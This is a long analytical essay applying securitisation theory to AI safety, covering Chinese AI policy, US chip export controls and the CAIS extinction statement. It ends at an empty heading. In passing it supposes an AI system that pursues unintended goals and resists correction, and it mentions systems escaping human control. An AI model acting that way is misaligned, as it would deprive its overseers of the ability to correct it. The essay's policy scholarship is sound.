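# Who can make AI safety a security issue

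## What the Copenhagen School means by making something a security issue

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The word comes from banking. According to *Securitization Theory* (Balzacq, 2011), Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, brought it into the study of security in 1989. Over the following decade, he and his colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, whom other scholars came to call the Copenhagen School, built a theory around it. The theory took its full form in *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998), which described security as a particular type of politics that can arise over a wide range of issues.

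The Copenhagen School was writing as the Cold War ended, when security scholars disagreed about the scope of their field. One camp wanted to confine it to the use of military force, while another wanted to add poverty, migration, pollution and much else. Wæver agreed that non-military matters could become security matters, but he worried that the label would spread until it covered the whole political agenda. Baele and Thomson explain in a textbook chapter, also called *Securitization Theory*, that he thought the field lacked an account of how a particular issue acquires the label. Researchers have since applied the theory mostly to migration, religion, the environment and health, and they have done so mostly in Europe. Baele and Thomson counted more than seventy articles on securitisation in the European journal *Security Dialogue* since 1995, and three in the American journal *Security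 Studies*.

Artificial intelligence is a newer case. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which some researchers think could extend to human extinction. Some who hold that view want governments to respond as they would to a war or a pandemic, but it is unclear whose claims could bring that about. The candidates include state security officials, scientists who speak for humanity, and the companies that build the systems. It may also be that no particular person or group can do it, or that nobody should. To weigh these views, we need terms for who is speaking to whom and a way to distinguish claims that have succeeded from those that have only been made forcefully.

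### Security as something a speaker does

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected to treating security as a reality that exists before anyone talks about it. Realists, who long dominated the study of international relations, treat the danger posed by some states and weapons as a fact for analysts to measure. Wæver also objected to the common assumption that more security is always better.

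His alternative drew on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. When a bride says "I do", her words help to make the marriage. Austin separated the content of such an utterance from the act the speaker performs in making it (a promise, a warning) and from its effect on listeners. Wæver argued that an official who calls something a matter of security performs an act of this kind. The official moves the matter into a special category and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Austin's distinctions raise the question of whether the act is complete once the official has spoken or only once somebody has accepted the claim, and much of the later argument about the theory is about this question.

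None of this implies that the threat is imaginary. Scholars of securitisation mostly set aside whether a threat is real, because people with power can ignore a true warning or go to war over a false one. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens its review of the field with George W. Bush's success in persuading a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The theory therefore can't help decide whether advanced AI endangers humanity, but it can help explain what happens to the claim that it does.

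Wæver favoured desecuritisation, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. This was partly because of the history of Communist Europe, where leaders had for decades been able to suppress dissent or contact with the West by calling it a threat to the state. The same history gave him his best example of powerful speakers whose claims stopped working. Holding office had been enough to make such claims work in earlier crises, but in 1989 it suddenly was not. On his account, the regimes collapsed from the centre because nobody in the elite wanted to issue the usual call to order when the final crisis came.

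### The sequence and its parts

The Copenhagen School classes any issue as non-politicised, meaning the state does not deal with it; politicised, meaning parties and officials argue over it in the usual way; or securitised. An issue becomes securitised through a sequence of steps.

Making something a security issue begins with a securitising move, a public claim that something threatens survival and needs urgent action. The person or body that makes the move is the securitising actor. In 1995 Wæver had state elites in mind, and wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". The 1998 book includes a wider range of actors, including political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups.

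The securitising actor must present something, called the referent object, as being in danger and having a right to survive. For Wæver in 1995, this was ultimately always the state. The 1998 book also allows collective identities, and later work adds macrosecuritisation, in which the referent object is larger than a state and may be humanity as a whole. In national securitisation, the narrower and more familiar kind, the referent object is one state and the source of danger is usually a named rival.

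The audience is the group whose acceptance the securitising actor needs. Without that acceptance, the actor has made only a securitising move. In a later definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes, Buzan and Wæver describe securitisation as a successful speech act that builds a shared understanding within a political community "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object". This understanding enables the call for extraordinary measures, which are actions that ordinary rules and bargaining would not allow, such as secrecy, bans or seizure of control.

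The Copenhagen School also describes functional actors, which strongly affect decisions on an issue without being the referent object or calling for its protection. The book's chapter on the environment gives industry as an example. A polluting company does not claim that the river is in mortal danger, and nobody proposes to save the company, but the state of the river depends heavily on what the company does. Floyd (2020), in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, finds the category badly underdeveloped. Buzan told her that he and his two co-authors had "pulled [it] out of the air", and she objects that a polluter is better described as the source of the threat. Her objection has some merit, and it will matter for AI companies, which build the systems that people fear and also advise governments on how to control them. The category is still worth keeping, because a company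 can have a lot of influence over an outcome but little blame for the danger, or the reverse.

### What makes a claim likely to succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde hold that calling something a security issue is not enough to make it one. They describe three kinds of facilitating conditions, which make acceptance of the claim more likely but don't guarantee it.

A securitising move has a recognisable form. The speaker claims that something we value will cease to exist, that after a certain point it will be too late to save it, and that acting now could prevent the loss. A warning sounds like ordinary policy advice if it has no deadline, and it gives officials nothing to do if it offers no remedy.

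The speaker's standing also matters. According to the 1998 book, the speaker must have social capital and a position of authority, a passage Léonard and Kaunert cite in a chapter of Balzacq's volume. Standing depends on the listener, so a physicist may carry great weight with a science ministry and very little with a finance committee. A speaker can also lose it. Wæver points out that whoever declares an emergency raises the stakes and risks losing general authority if the declaration fails.

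The last condition concerns the threat itself. Audiences accept claims more easily when they fit what the book calls "conditions historically associated with the threat". A foreign army crossing the border needs little explanation, because everyone knows what has followed in the past. When a danger has no precedent, the speaker has to establish by argument what the audience would otherwise know from history.

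The Covid-19 pandemic, which Baele and Thomson treat as close to a textbook case, illustrates the school's terms. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that their country was "at war". This was a securitising move, and Macron was the securitising actor. He said his measures would protect the safety of fellow citizens and the cohesion of the nation, so these were the referent objects. The audience was the citizenry, whose compliance the measures required. Few democracies had seen such extraordinary measures in peacetime. Leaders in several countries imposed curfews and lockdowns, and in the United States Donald Trump placed the production of medical supplies under the coordination of two cabinet secretaries. Manufacturers of masks and ventilators fit the description of functional actors, since their output limited what any government could do, although they were neither referent objects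 nor securitising actors.

The conditions for success were about as good as they ever get. Leaders put their claims in the language of war, they had the standing of heads of government, and people already knew that infectious diseases kill. Acceptance was still incomplete, as critics demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and more proportionate rules, and Sweden largely did without the language of war. Governments desecuritised the virus when they later lifted the lockdowns and returned it to the ordinary business of health departments. The virus endangered people everywhere, but the leaders of France, Israel, Jordan and the United States each made claims on behalf of their own country, which shows that a global threat can still lead to national securitisation.

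### The dispute over what counts as success

Most cases are harder to classify than a pandemic lockdown, and the 1998 book gives more than one standard for judging them. In a passage that Floyd quotes, the book says that successful securitisation involves an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between the parties that come from breaking free of rules. Elsewhere it sets a looser standard that doesn't require anyone to act. The claim need only gain enough resonance to create a platform from which someone could legitimise emergency measures, or other steps that would not have been possible before.

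The book is also unclear about who decides. Léonard and Kaunert compare a sentence in which the audience determines whether securitisation has succeeded with another, three pages later, in which the actor decides whether to handle something as an existential threat. Acceptance does not have to be free either. According to the book, any political order rests on coercion as well as consent, and it concludes only that there is "some need to argue one's case". This gives little guidance to a researcher who wants to know whether a given parliament or public has accepted a claim, and several critics have complained that the theory leaves open which audience must accept what, to what degree and for how long.

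Nicole Jackson, who studied the trafficking of people and drugs in post-Soviet Central Asia, proposed treating a change in policy as the indicator that securitisation had occurred. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka see the appeal but point out that policy changes by degrees, so analysts would still have to decide how much change is enough. For example, they would have to decide whether a larger budget or a new reporting duty counts.

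Other critics go further and drop the requirement of an exceptional measure. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones that governments create inside airports, where people have fewer rights than they would a few metres further on, and found that governments set them up through ordinary kinds of law. Balzacq made a similar argument about the European Union's police and border databases. Once officials could link these databases, the reach of security work grew and some staff came to see themselves as security professionals, without any leader having to declare an emergency. If these critics are right, broken rules are a poor sign of securitisation, because an administration can do a great deal without breaking any.

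This second group of critics seems to be right about rules, since an analyst who waits for a state of emergency will miss most of what governments do in the name of security. But if analysts move entirely to practices, and the routine work of any agency can count as securitisation, the concept risks covering everything. Wæver set out to solve that problem, and Baele and Thomson report complaints that the concept has already become a catch-all. Moving entirely to practices also makes it difficult to study who can make a claim hold, because there is no speaker to credit if nobody made a claim.

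### A test in three steps

A workable test, drawing on both sides, is that securitisation has occurred when officials adopt the language of security, the relevant audience accepts the claim, and measures follow that would otherwise have been refused.

The wording step concerns whether ministers, agencies or legislators have begun to describe the issue as a threat to survival in their own speeches and documents. People who don't hold office can make securitising moves too. Floyd, drawing on work by Juha Vuori, describes how they use the language of security to push an issue on to the agenda of those in office. But such a move is a request, and one of those officeholders has to take it up. Wording is the easiest of the three steps to observe and therefore the easiest to overrate, since a minister can borrow a phrase for a conference speech and never act on it.

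The best evidence that an audience has accepted a security claim is an action it could have refused to take, such as a vote, an appropriation, or an agency's agreement to carry out an order it had the means to resist. Opinion polls are much weaker evidence when public refusal could not have stopped the measure.

The test departs most from the strict reading of the 1998 book in its measures step, which does not require a measure to break a rule. A ban, a secret programme, a compulsory inspection or even a shared database counts, provided that ordinary bargaining would have blocked it. The evidence for that is always indirect, because it concerns what would have happened without the security claim. It is strongest when the same legislature or ministry had rejected the same measure before the claim took hold. Comparison with a similar issue that was never presented as a security matter is weaker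 but still useful. Without any comparison, the passage of a new law does not show that ordinary bargaining would have blocked it.

The steps need not come in this order, since governments sometimes act first and seek approval afterwards. The test will also miss some of what critics who focus on practice care about, such as an intelligence agency that extends its monitoring year by year without anyone declaring a threat. This limitation matters, but it is acceptable when the aim is to compare speakers.

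### Why one audience is rarely enough

That test depends on "the relevant audience", but the 1998 book gives practical examples of securitising actors and none of audiences, and Wæver later conceded that the concept of audience needed a better definition. Mark Salter, who studied Canadian airport security, proposed at least four settings in which a claim may be heard: popular, elite, technocratic and scientific. Each has its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good argument. He uses the debate over global warming in the 1980s and 1990s to illustrate how a claim can succeed with scientists or technical officials and still fail with political leaders and the public.

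Léonard and Kaunert accept this but find Salter's settings so disconnected from one another that it is hard to see how they produce a policy. To connect them, they use a model of policy change by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, someone persuades decision-makers that a condition (bad weather, illness, poverty) is a problem they ought to tackle, usually with statistics or a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on possible solutions, often before anyone has agreed that there is a problem, and are persuaded by knowledge and feasibility. In the politics stream, the audience consists of decision-makers and the general public, and the main activity is bargaining, in which unconvinced people must get something in return for their support. Policy changes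 when the streams briefly come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who have a solution ready and wait for such a window. Léonard and Kaunert see a securitising actor as a special sort of policy entrepreneur.

Their own example is a British proposal of 2003 to process asylum claims outside the territory of the European Union. Official figures released that February showed a record 85,865 applications in 2002, and the government used such figures to present asylum-seekers as a security threat. The figures did much to persuade audiences in Britain. But the scheme needed the cooperation of other member states, so the decisive bargaining was with foreign governments, which had no particular reason to be swayed by British statistics or newspapers.

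The same difficulty arises wherever a governance network makes policy, with ministries, agencies, companies, experts and campaign groups jointly shaping decisions and none in full command. AI policy is made this way. A securitising actor who persuades one part of the network may find that another part holds the power to act. A statute needs a legislature, restrictions on exporting computer chips work badly unless allied governments join in, and inspecting an unreleased AI model requires the consent of the company that owns it unless a law compels it. Because the audience depends on the measure, a speaker who asks for several measures must persuade several audiences, which may respond to quite different arguments.

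Where there are several audiences, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the enabling audience, the one that ultimately empowers the securitising actor or some other authority to act. They also distinguish moral support, which may come from the public, from the formal mandate that an institution such as a parliament provides. Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows that an actor can obtain the mandate without the moral support. Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support, but Parliament gave its formal agreement and the invasion went ahead. In terms of the three-step test, Parliament was the relevant audience for that measure.

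Floyd doubts that audiences have even this much power. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015 in West Africa, many people in the affected areas denied that the disease was as lethal as officials claimed, and some attacked the workers who came to bury the dead safely. The emergency response continued anyway. Her example is good evidence against the idea that the people a measure is meant to protect must consent to it. It is less damaging to the idea of an enabling audience, because the response depended on the approval of the governments and organisations that supplied the money and personnel, not that of the villagers. Those governments and organisations had accepted the claim that the outbreak was a threat. In September 2014 Barack Obama called it a potential threat to global security and announced a military command centre in Liberia.

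Most of the theory's cases come from democracies. In authoritarian states, endorsement often rests on coercion, which makes acceptance hard for outsiders to judge. Vuori, who has applied the theory to China, defines an audience as those able to give the securitising actor what the actor wants. This definition applies more widely than most, and in a one-party state the audience may be a handful of senior officials. For claims made on behalf of all humanity, Buzan and Wæver themselves concede in their work on macrosecuritisation that the relevant audience is very difficult and perhaps impossible to identify. No parliament represents all of humanity and could vote to accept a warning about human extinction. In practice, the measures have to come from particular states, companies and international bodies, each with its own reasons for accepting such a warning.

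### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Distinguishing safety from security avoids a good deal of confusion. In engineering, safety is protection against harm from accidents or from the way a system is built, while security is protection against harm from an adversary. In AI, a medical system that recommends a wrong dose because of a flaw in its training is a safety problem, and the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service is a security problem.

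This distinction differs from the one between ordinary and securitised issues, although the two overlap. A safety problem can become securitised. Covid-19 had no intentions, for example, but leaders still spoke of being at war with it. Much security work is also ordinary, such as changing passwords or locking a server room. Some scholars think a better model for many dangers is risk-based security, in which people manage a lasting risk through precautions without declaring an emergency. An official who speaks of "AI security" may therefore be claiming that survival is at stake or referring to routine measures such as passwords.

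The choice between "safety" and "security" still has consequences. Wæver argued that the field of security grew up around contests of will, in which one party tries to impose itself on another that resists. He thought environmental damage fitted badly into this field because, however serious, it is generally unintentional. He also thought that talk of security calls up an image of threat and defence, with the state as defender. Calling a safety problem a security problem therefore invites people to look for an enemy, and to look to the state, including its defence and intelligence agencies, for protection. AI is harder to classify than pollution, because a system that pursued goals its developers never intended, and resisted correction, would be an accident that behaved something like an adversary.

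Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a translator has to decide from context whether *rengong zhineng anquan* means "AI safety" or "AI security". An English version of a Chinese policy document can therefore sound more alarmed or warlike than the original, or less so, depending on the translator. Because *anquan* alone is ambiguous, the wording step of the test has to check whether a Chinese text names an enemy, whether it refers to survival, and whether it uses the fixed compound *guojia anquan* (national security).

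## The view that state security officials decide

On the simplest view, only people who hold state authority can make AI safety a security issue. Wæver came close to this view in 1995, when he tied security to the declarations of elites. Its supporters accept that scientists, campaigners and companies can make securitising moves, but they think only an official can complete one. Those with the authority to do so include soldiers and spies, presidents and ministers when they act on grounds of national security, and agencies such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that decides which sensitive technologies American firms may sell abroad.

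### What officials can do that others cannot

Officials decide what to classify, so a minister who warns of a danger can cite intelligence that most of the audience will never see, whereas other scientists can check and dispute a scientist's evidence. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that secrecy also affects how people see the technology itself. When a government moves advanced AI work into classified programmes, people who would otherwise form their own opinion of it can no longer see it, and few other accounts of the danger compete with the official one.

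Officials can also fund a programme, refuse a visa to a foreign researcher, block an investment or stop a shipment of computer chips. They choose the names and purposes of public bodies, as the British government did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025.

The best argument for this view is that the official who makes the claim sometimes already has the legal power to act on it. A scientist who wants an export ban has to persuade a minister, who may have to persuade a cabinet. A minister who already has the power to impose the ban can skip much of this and may need to persuade only a few colleagues and a legal department. Even a president, though, needs agencies to carry out orders and courts not to overturn them.

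If this view is right, AI becomes a security issue when officials want it to be one and stops being one when they change their minds. Chinese AI policy and American controls on chip exports are good places to look for this pattern.

### How Beijing frames AI as a security matter

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) applied the Copenhagen School's terms to official Chinese discourse on AI. The best-known document in that discourse is the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The council called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote that the major developed countries were developing it partly to protect their national security (*guojia anquan* in the original Chinese).

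Zeng argues that the central government is securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traces the security framing to old anxieties about Chinese technology and the regime's need to protect its own rule, and thinks great-power tension has strengthened it. He developed the argument in his book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, where he connects the framing to the "century of humiliation", the official name for the period of foreign domination from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. People who learned this history at school need little further persuasion that technological backwardness endangers China.

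The book suggests that even such a powerful government needed to mobilise others because Chinese AI policy was less centralised than foreigners assumed. Local governments took general cues from Beijing and wrote their own strategies with companies and research institutes, and the national plan built on existing local projects. Zeng regards the plan as closer to a political manifesto than to a set of orders. A central government in that position has reason to give everyone else a motive for joining in, and national security is a strong one.

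Forsyth, in *Book Review*, sees a contradiction between securitisation, which he reads as the act of a centralised, unified government, and a picture of scattered and semi-chaotic policymaking. This objection seems weak, because a government that everyone automatically obeyed would not need to persuade an audience. He argues more convincingly that the local origins of the policy reveal little about who runs it now. Beijing may have taken over what the provinces began, and he expects geopolitics to increasingly drive Chinese AI policy, whatever drove it at first.

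The Chinese case easily passes the wording step of the three-step test. Acceptance is harder to judge, although Zeng thinks the security framing has helped to convince domestic actors. There is little evidence of extraordinary measures, because a government can adopt a development plan, with its targets and encouragement for industry, through ordinary politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, which does not suggest an emergency.

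Officials also described a different danger from the one that worries AI safety researchers. They presented China as threatened by having too little AI, so the remedy was to build more. But Zeng warns that an inward-looking, techno-nationalist policy could seriously damage China's AI industry and its hopes of leading the field. He adds in his book that security talk in Beijing encouraged the same in Washington and allied capitals, and that the resulting restrictions put off investors, entrepreneurs and skilled staff.

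### ChatGPT and the rules that followed

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Chinese officials a different kind of danger to talk about. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes the chatbot's success as the cause of two Chinese anxieties. One was the familiar fear of losing ground to the United States, and the other was that the technology could threaten ideological and regime security.

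*被重塑的世界?* (roughly, "A World Reshaped?"), a Chinese essay that the Washington think tank CSIS published in English, illustrates the second argument. Its premise is that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms can influence what it takes in and which answers it tends to give, and so gains power over what its users read and discuss. The essay describes the resulting ideological penetration as more subtle than in any earlier contest between states. On this account, a foreign chatbot is dangerous even when it works as its developer intended.

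According to Zeng, China responded by regulating generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) while continuing to develop its own. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in July 2023. In *The Ideological Infrastructure of Chinese AI*, a student thesis at Leiden University, Amiel (2025) examined these measures, two earlier sets of rules and a dozen related central-government documents. He found that oversight concentrates on systems able to sway public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must register and assess them and make the origin of their output traceable. The rules also make "Core Socialist Values" part of companies' duties, and Amiel concludes that Party-centred nationalism determined which instruments the government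 chose.

The July 2023 measures built on two earlier sets of rules, which is evidence against treating them as the extraordinary measure that completed a securitisation. The Cyberspace Administration published its rules on recommendation algorithms in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. It published its rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar content, on 11 December 2022, too soon after ChatGPT's release to be a response to it. China would probably have regulated chatbots in some form anyway, but the security claim may have sped up the process and sharpened its focus on ideology.

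The case still supports the view that officials decide, because the Cyberspace Administration could write and enforce the rules without winning an election or a contested vote. It is much weaker evidence that officials had taken up AI safety in the sense of preventing systems from escaping human control, because they were mainly protecting the Party's hold on public opinion.

Zeng also describes how the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models rivalled American ones, caused anxiety in the United States in turn and intensified competition between the two countries. Officials in each country could cite the other's progress as evidence for their own claims.

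### Whether distant AI is easier to securitise

According to Max, officials can securitise some kinds of AI more easily than others. He divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human ability across many fields, into two classes. "Low-AGI" is a product that companies sell to the public and regulators oversee. "High-AGI" is a state system that a small group develops in secret for military or intelligence use.

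His argument borrows from construal-level theory in social psychology, which holds that people picture things they know at first hand in concrete detail and remote things in abstract, simplified terms. An official who calls an everyday AI product a threat to civilisation therefore has to contend with what its users and developers have seen of its errors and benefits. Hardly anyone has first-hand experience of a rival state's classified system, so a claim about it meets less resistance.

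Max names three things that would help officials move commercial AI into the second class. The technology could advance until a decisive military advantage looked plausible. Governments could require security clearances for the leading work, which would create the distance that makes abstract claims persuasive. An existing rivalry could also prepare audiences to accept such claims. Max counts the American chip controls as a success, but he considers it uncertain whether the United States will persuade Europeans that relying on Chinese AI hardware endangers them, because many European firms have had good experiences with Chinese suppliers.

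Nobody has yet tested this proposal. Max's paper is conceptual and includes no survey, experiment or measure of how distant an audience feels from an AI system. He leaves as questions for future research which attempts succeed and whether effects of distance can be observed in AI policy at all. His examples illustrate the idea, but they can't separate the effects of distance from those of rivalry, because the AI that audiences know least about is often also the AI of a feared opponent.

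The idea is also in tension with the Copenhagen School's view that a threat is easier to accept when it resembles known dangers, as Covid-19 did. The two positions are compatible if a threat is easier to accept when it combines a familiar danger with an unfamiliar technology. A secret Chinese weapons programme does this, whereas a chatbot is a familiar technology that people use to write emails, and the human extinction that some researchers think it may lead to is an unfamiliar danger.

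### The chip export controls

American controls on chip exports are the clearest case so far of a government presenting AI as a national security issue and audiences accepting it. They had a precedent in 2019, when the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist, which barred American firms from selling it parts, and lobbied other countries to reject its equipment, as The Ideas Letter's *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists* recounts.

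On 7 October 2022, under Joe Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further. It required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, with a general presumption that it would refuse applications. It justified the rule by pointing to China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

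The bureau hardly had to seek acceptance for its controls on American companies. Congress had given it the necessary powers in 2018, and it issued the rule without first inviting public comment. Chipmaking equipment was different because Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the most important machines. Their governments could have refused to cooperate, but both introduced their own controls in 2023. This is good evidence of acceptance by the standard of the three-step test, although American pressure contributed to their decisions.

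The measure also went well beyond ordinary trade policy. Max notes that commercial licensing had previously governed this trade, and until 2022 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its best products to most Chinese customers. An American administration would be very unlikely to close so large a market to an American company without a security argument.

Officials then spent several years adjusting the limits. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below them, and in October 2023 the bureau tightened the limits to cover those chips. Nvidia responded with a still weaker chip for China, the H20. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended the licensing requirement to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

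The H20 shows how quickly officials can reverse themselves. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in effect stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Ideas Letter likens the phrase to the Opium Wars. If Zeng is right about the sources of Chinese anxiety, Lutnick's wording would be very useful to a Chinese official who wants to present dependence on American chips as a threat.

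In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The bureau put this policy into a rule in January 2026, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class, subject to volume limits and testing in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

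China and the chips were still at least as dangerous by the standards officials had used in 2022, but the people in charge had changed their judgement. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the H200 decision but did not prevent it. The relaxation was partial, since licensing continued, and officials could describe the sales as good for American security because they kept Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Even so, a government that will accept a danger in return for a quarter of the sales revenue is no longer treating it as a matter of survival. Officials had partly desecuritised the policy by returning much of it to bargaining.

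### Whether officials borrow the threat

The main objection is that officials often get the idea of a threat from someone else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when technology and defence circles seized on China's development plan. A defence contractor soon paid for an article on the subject in *The Atlantic*. Chinese officials also drew on the ideas of others. Scholars wrote about the ideological dangers of ChatGPT, and the Carnegie Endowment finds that the global conversation about AI has had a growing influence on Chinese regulation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses twenty-five speech acts to investigate what drives securitisation in the United States, which would be unnecessary if officials simply decided. The relaxation of the chip controls also fits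 the objection, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that export bans would only help Chinese competitors.

Defenders of the view can reply that supplying an argument is different from having the authority to act on it. Officials hear many warnings and choose which to act on. Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in the Chinese market in both 2022 and 2025. The Biden administration overrode that interest, while the Trump administration largely accommodated it after first blocking the H20. Nvidia's wishes hardly changed, so they can't explain the difference.

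This is a good reply, but it does not prove enough to support the view. It shows only that a state measure requires an official's decision, which is nearly true by definition. Officials might not have seen a threat if contractors, scholars and companies had not described one to them, and an official who depends on others to understand a technology can reject their advice more easily than replace it. Officials also lack authority over what the state does not control. The bureau could stop a shipment at the border, but the rule did not let it see what an American company was training in its own data centre.

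Officials can also make AI a security issue without making AI safety one. The chip controls limited who could obtain powerful AI, but not how dangerous an American system might be. The Chinese rules protected the Party from what chatbots might tell people. In both countries, officials acted for the state or regime they served, as their jobs required, and none had a mandate to speak for humanity.

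## The view that scientists can speak for humanity

If officials often act on threats that other people have described to them, those people may have more influence than their lack of office suggests. On this view, AI scientists can speak for everyone and make a claim about survival that officials can't credibly make on their own. Losing control of advanced AI would be as dangerous in Beijing as in Washington, so scientists who warn about it can name humanity as the referent object without obviously taking a side.

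Scientists have no more of a mandate from humanity than officials do. Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, argues that securitisation theory leaves some people unheard while others try to speak for them. She was not writing about AI, but her point applies to any small group of researchers who issue warnings on behalf of humanity. The case for letting scientists speak for humanity therefore has to rest on their knowledge.

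### How knowledge can take the place of office

Computer security is the best precedent, because specialists named the danger before governments took it up. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) says that computer scientists began using the term "cyber security" in the early 1990s for weaknesses in networked machines. Politicians, companies and journalists soon talked about "electronic Pearl Harbors". Bill Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, and George W. Bush issued a national cyber security strategy in 2003. Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as a successful securitisation, although the Copenhagen School had dismissed it in a 1998 book as an attempt with no wider effects.

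They explain the specialists' influence partly by the difficulty of the subject, which changes quickly and which few outsiders can master. The absence of any earlier disaster also helped. Officials who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but nobody had lived through a large-scale collapse of computer networks. Listeners had to rely on people who seemed to understand how one might happen, and this gave computer scientists "the authority to speak about the unknown". A lack of precedent usually weakens a security claim, but it can therefore help an expert, because listeners have no common experience against which to check what the expert says.

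Hansen and Nissenbaum call it "technification" to present an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, in the service of aims that nobody could reasonably dispute. Technification lets experts make securitising moves while keeping their distance from ordinary politicians. Hansen and Nissenbaum are wary of it because it can hide political choices. A computer scientist may know better than a senator whether an AI system is likely to escape control, but has no special knowledge of how much medical progress a country should give up to reduce that risk. Willers similarly describes knowledge of cyber security as both technical and political in *Hvem er cybereksperten?* ("Who Is the Cyber Expert?").

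In *Science and Securitization* (2011), Trine Villumsen Berling distinguishes between the authority that science gives a speaker, the scientific facts that speakers use, and the process by which a contested matter comes to look objective. This helps explain why a famous scientist can have influence without new evidence, and why an official can use a scientific finding without inviting the scientist. Berling (2012) later applied the concepts of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to European security. Bourdieu described society as a set of fields, in each of which people compete for a form of capital that others in the field recognise. In his terms, a Nobel Prize is capital earned in science, which may or may not give the winner influence in a legislature.

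Experts have the most power when they also run the response. *Expert-Led Securitization* (Rubin and Baekkeskov, 2020) examines the 2009 influenza pandemic in Denmark and Sweden. Its title refers to cases in which experts dominate the administrative process that follows a security claim. Sweden offered the vaccine to its whole population, while Denmark offered it mainly to people at particular risk. Expertise clearly mattered, but it did not lead both countries to the same policy. The experts worked within health administrations that already had budgets and legal powers. Most AI scientists have neither, so they depend much more on persuading others.

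### The Center for AI Safety statement

The best-known attempt to do this is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, and they placed that danger alongside nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 people had signed by the day it appeared. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems, also signed, as did several prominent Chinese researchers.

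The referent object is humanity, since extinction threatens everyone, and the signatories named no enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed texts that included statements by the center, and found that American scientific and technical bodies mostly present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave readers precedents that AI lacks. In May 2023 people remembered Covid-19, and governments already had ministries, budgets and treaties for both dangers. But states control nuclear weapons through secrecy, inspection and deterrence, while they respond to pandemics mainly through monitoring and public health measures. A reader could therefore accept the comparison without knowing which approach the signatories wanted for AI.

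They left this open on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. An open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the heads of the three companies had not signed it. Leaving out any such measure made a broader coalition possible, but it also made the securitising move incomplete, because the sentence names an existential threat without giving a deadline or a way to avert the danger.

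In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change. Quoting the sentence meets the wording step of the three-step test, but the proposal does little for the other two steps, because ordinary politics can easily provide a panel that reports on a danger.

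Because the statement proposed no measure, others could also add their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites the statement as evidence that many experts worry about losing control of AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and they call on the American national security community to prepare for one. The company heads who had signed the same statement kept developing AI. The statement gives governments little guidance because it is compatible with both halting development and continuing it.

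### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

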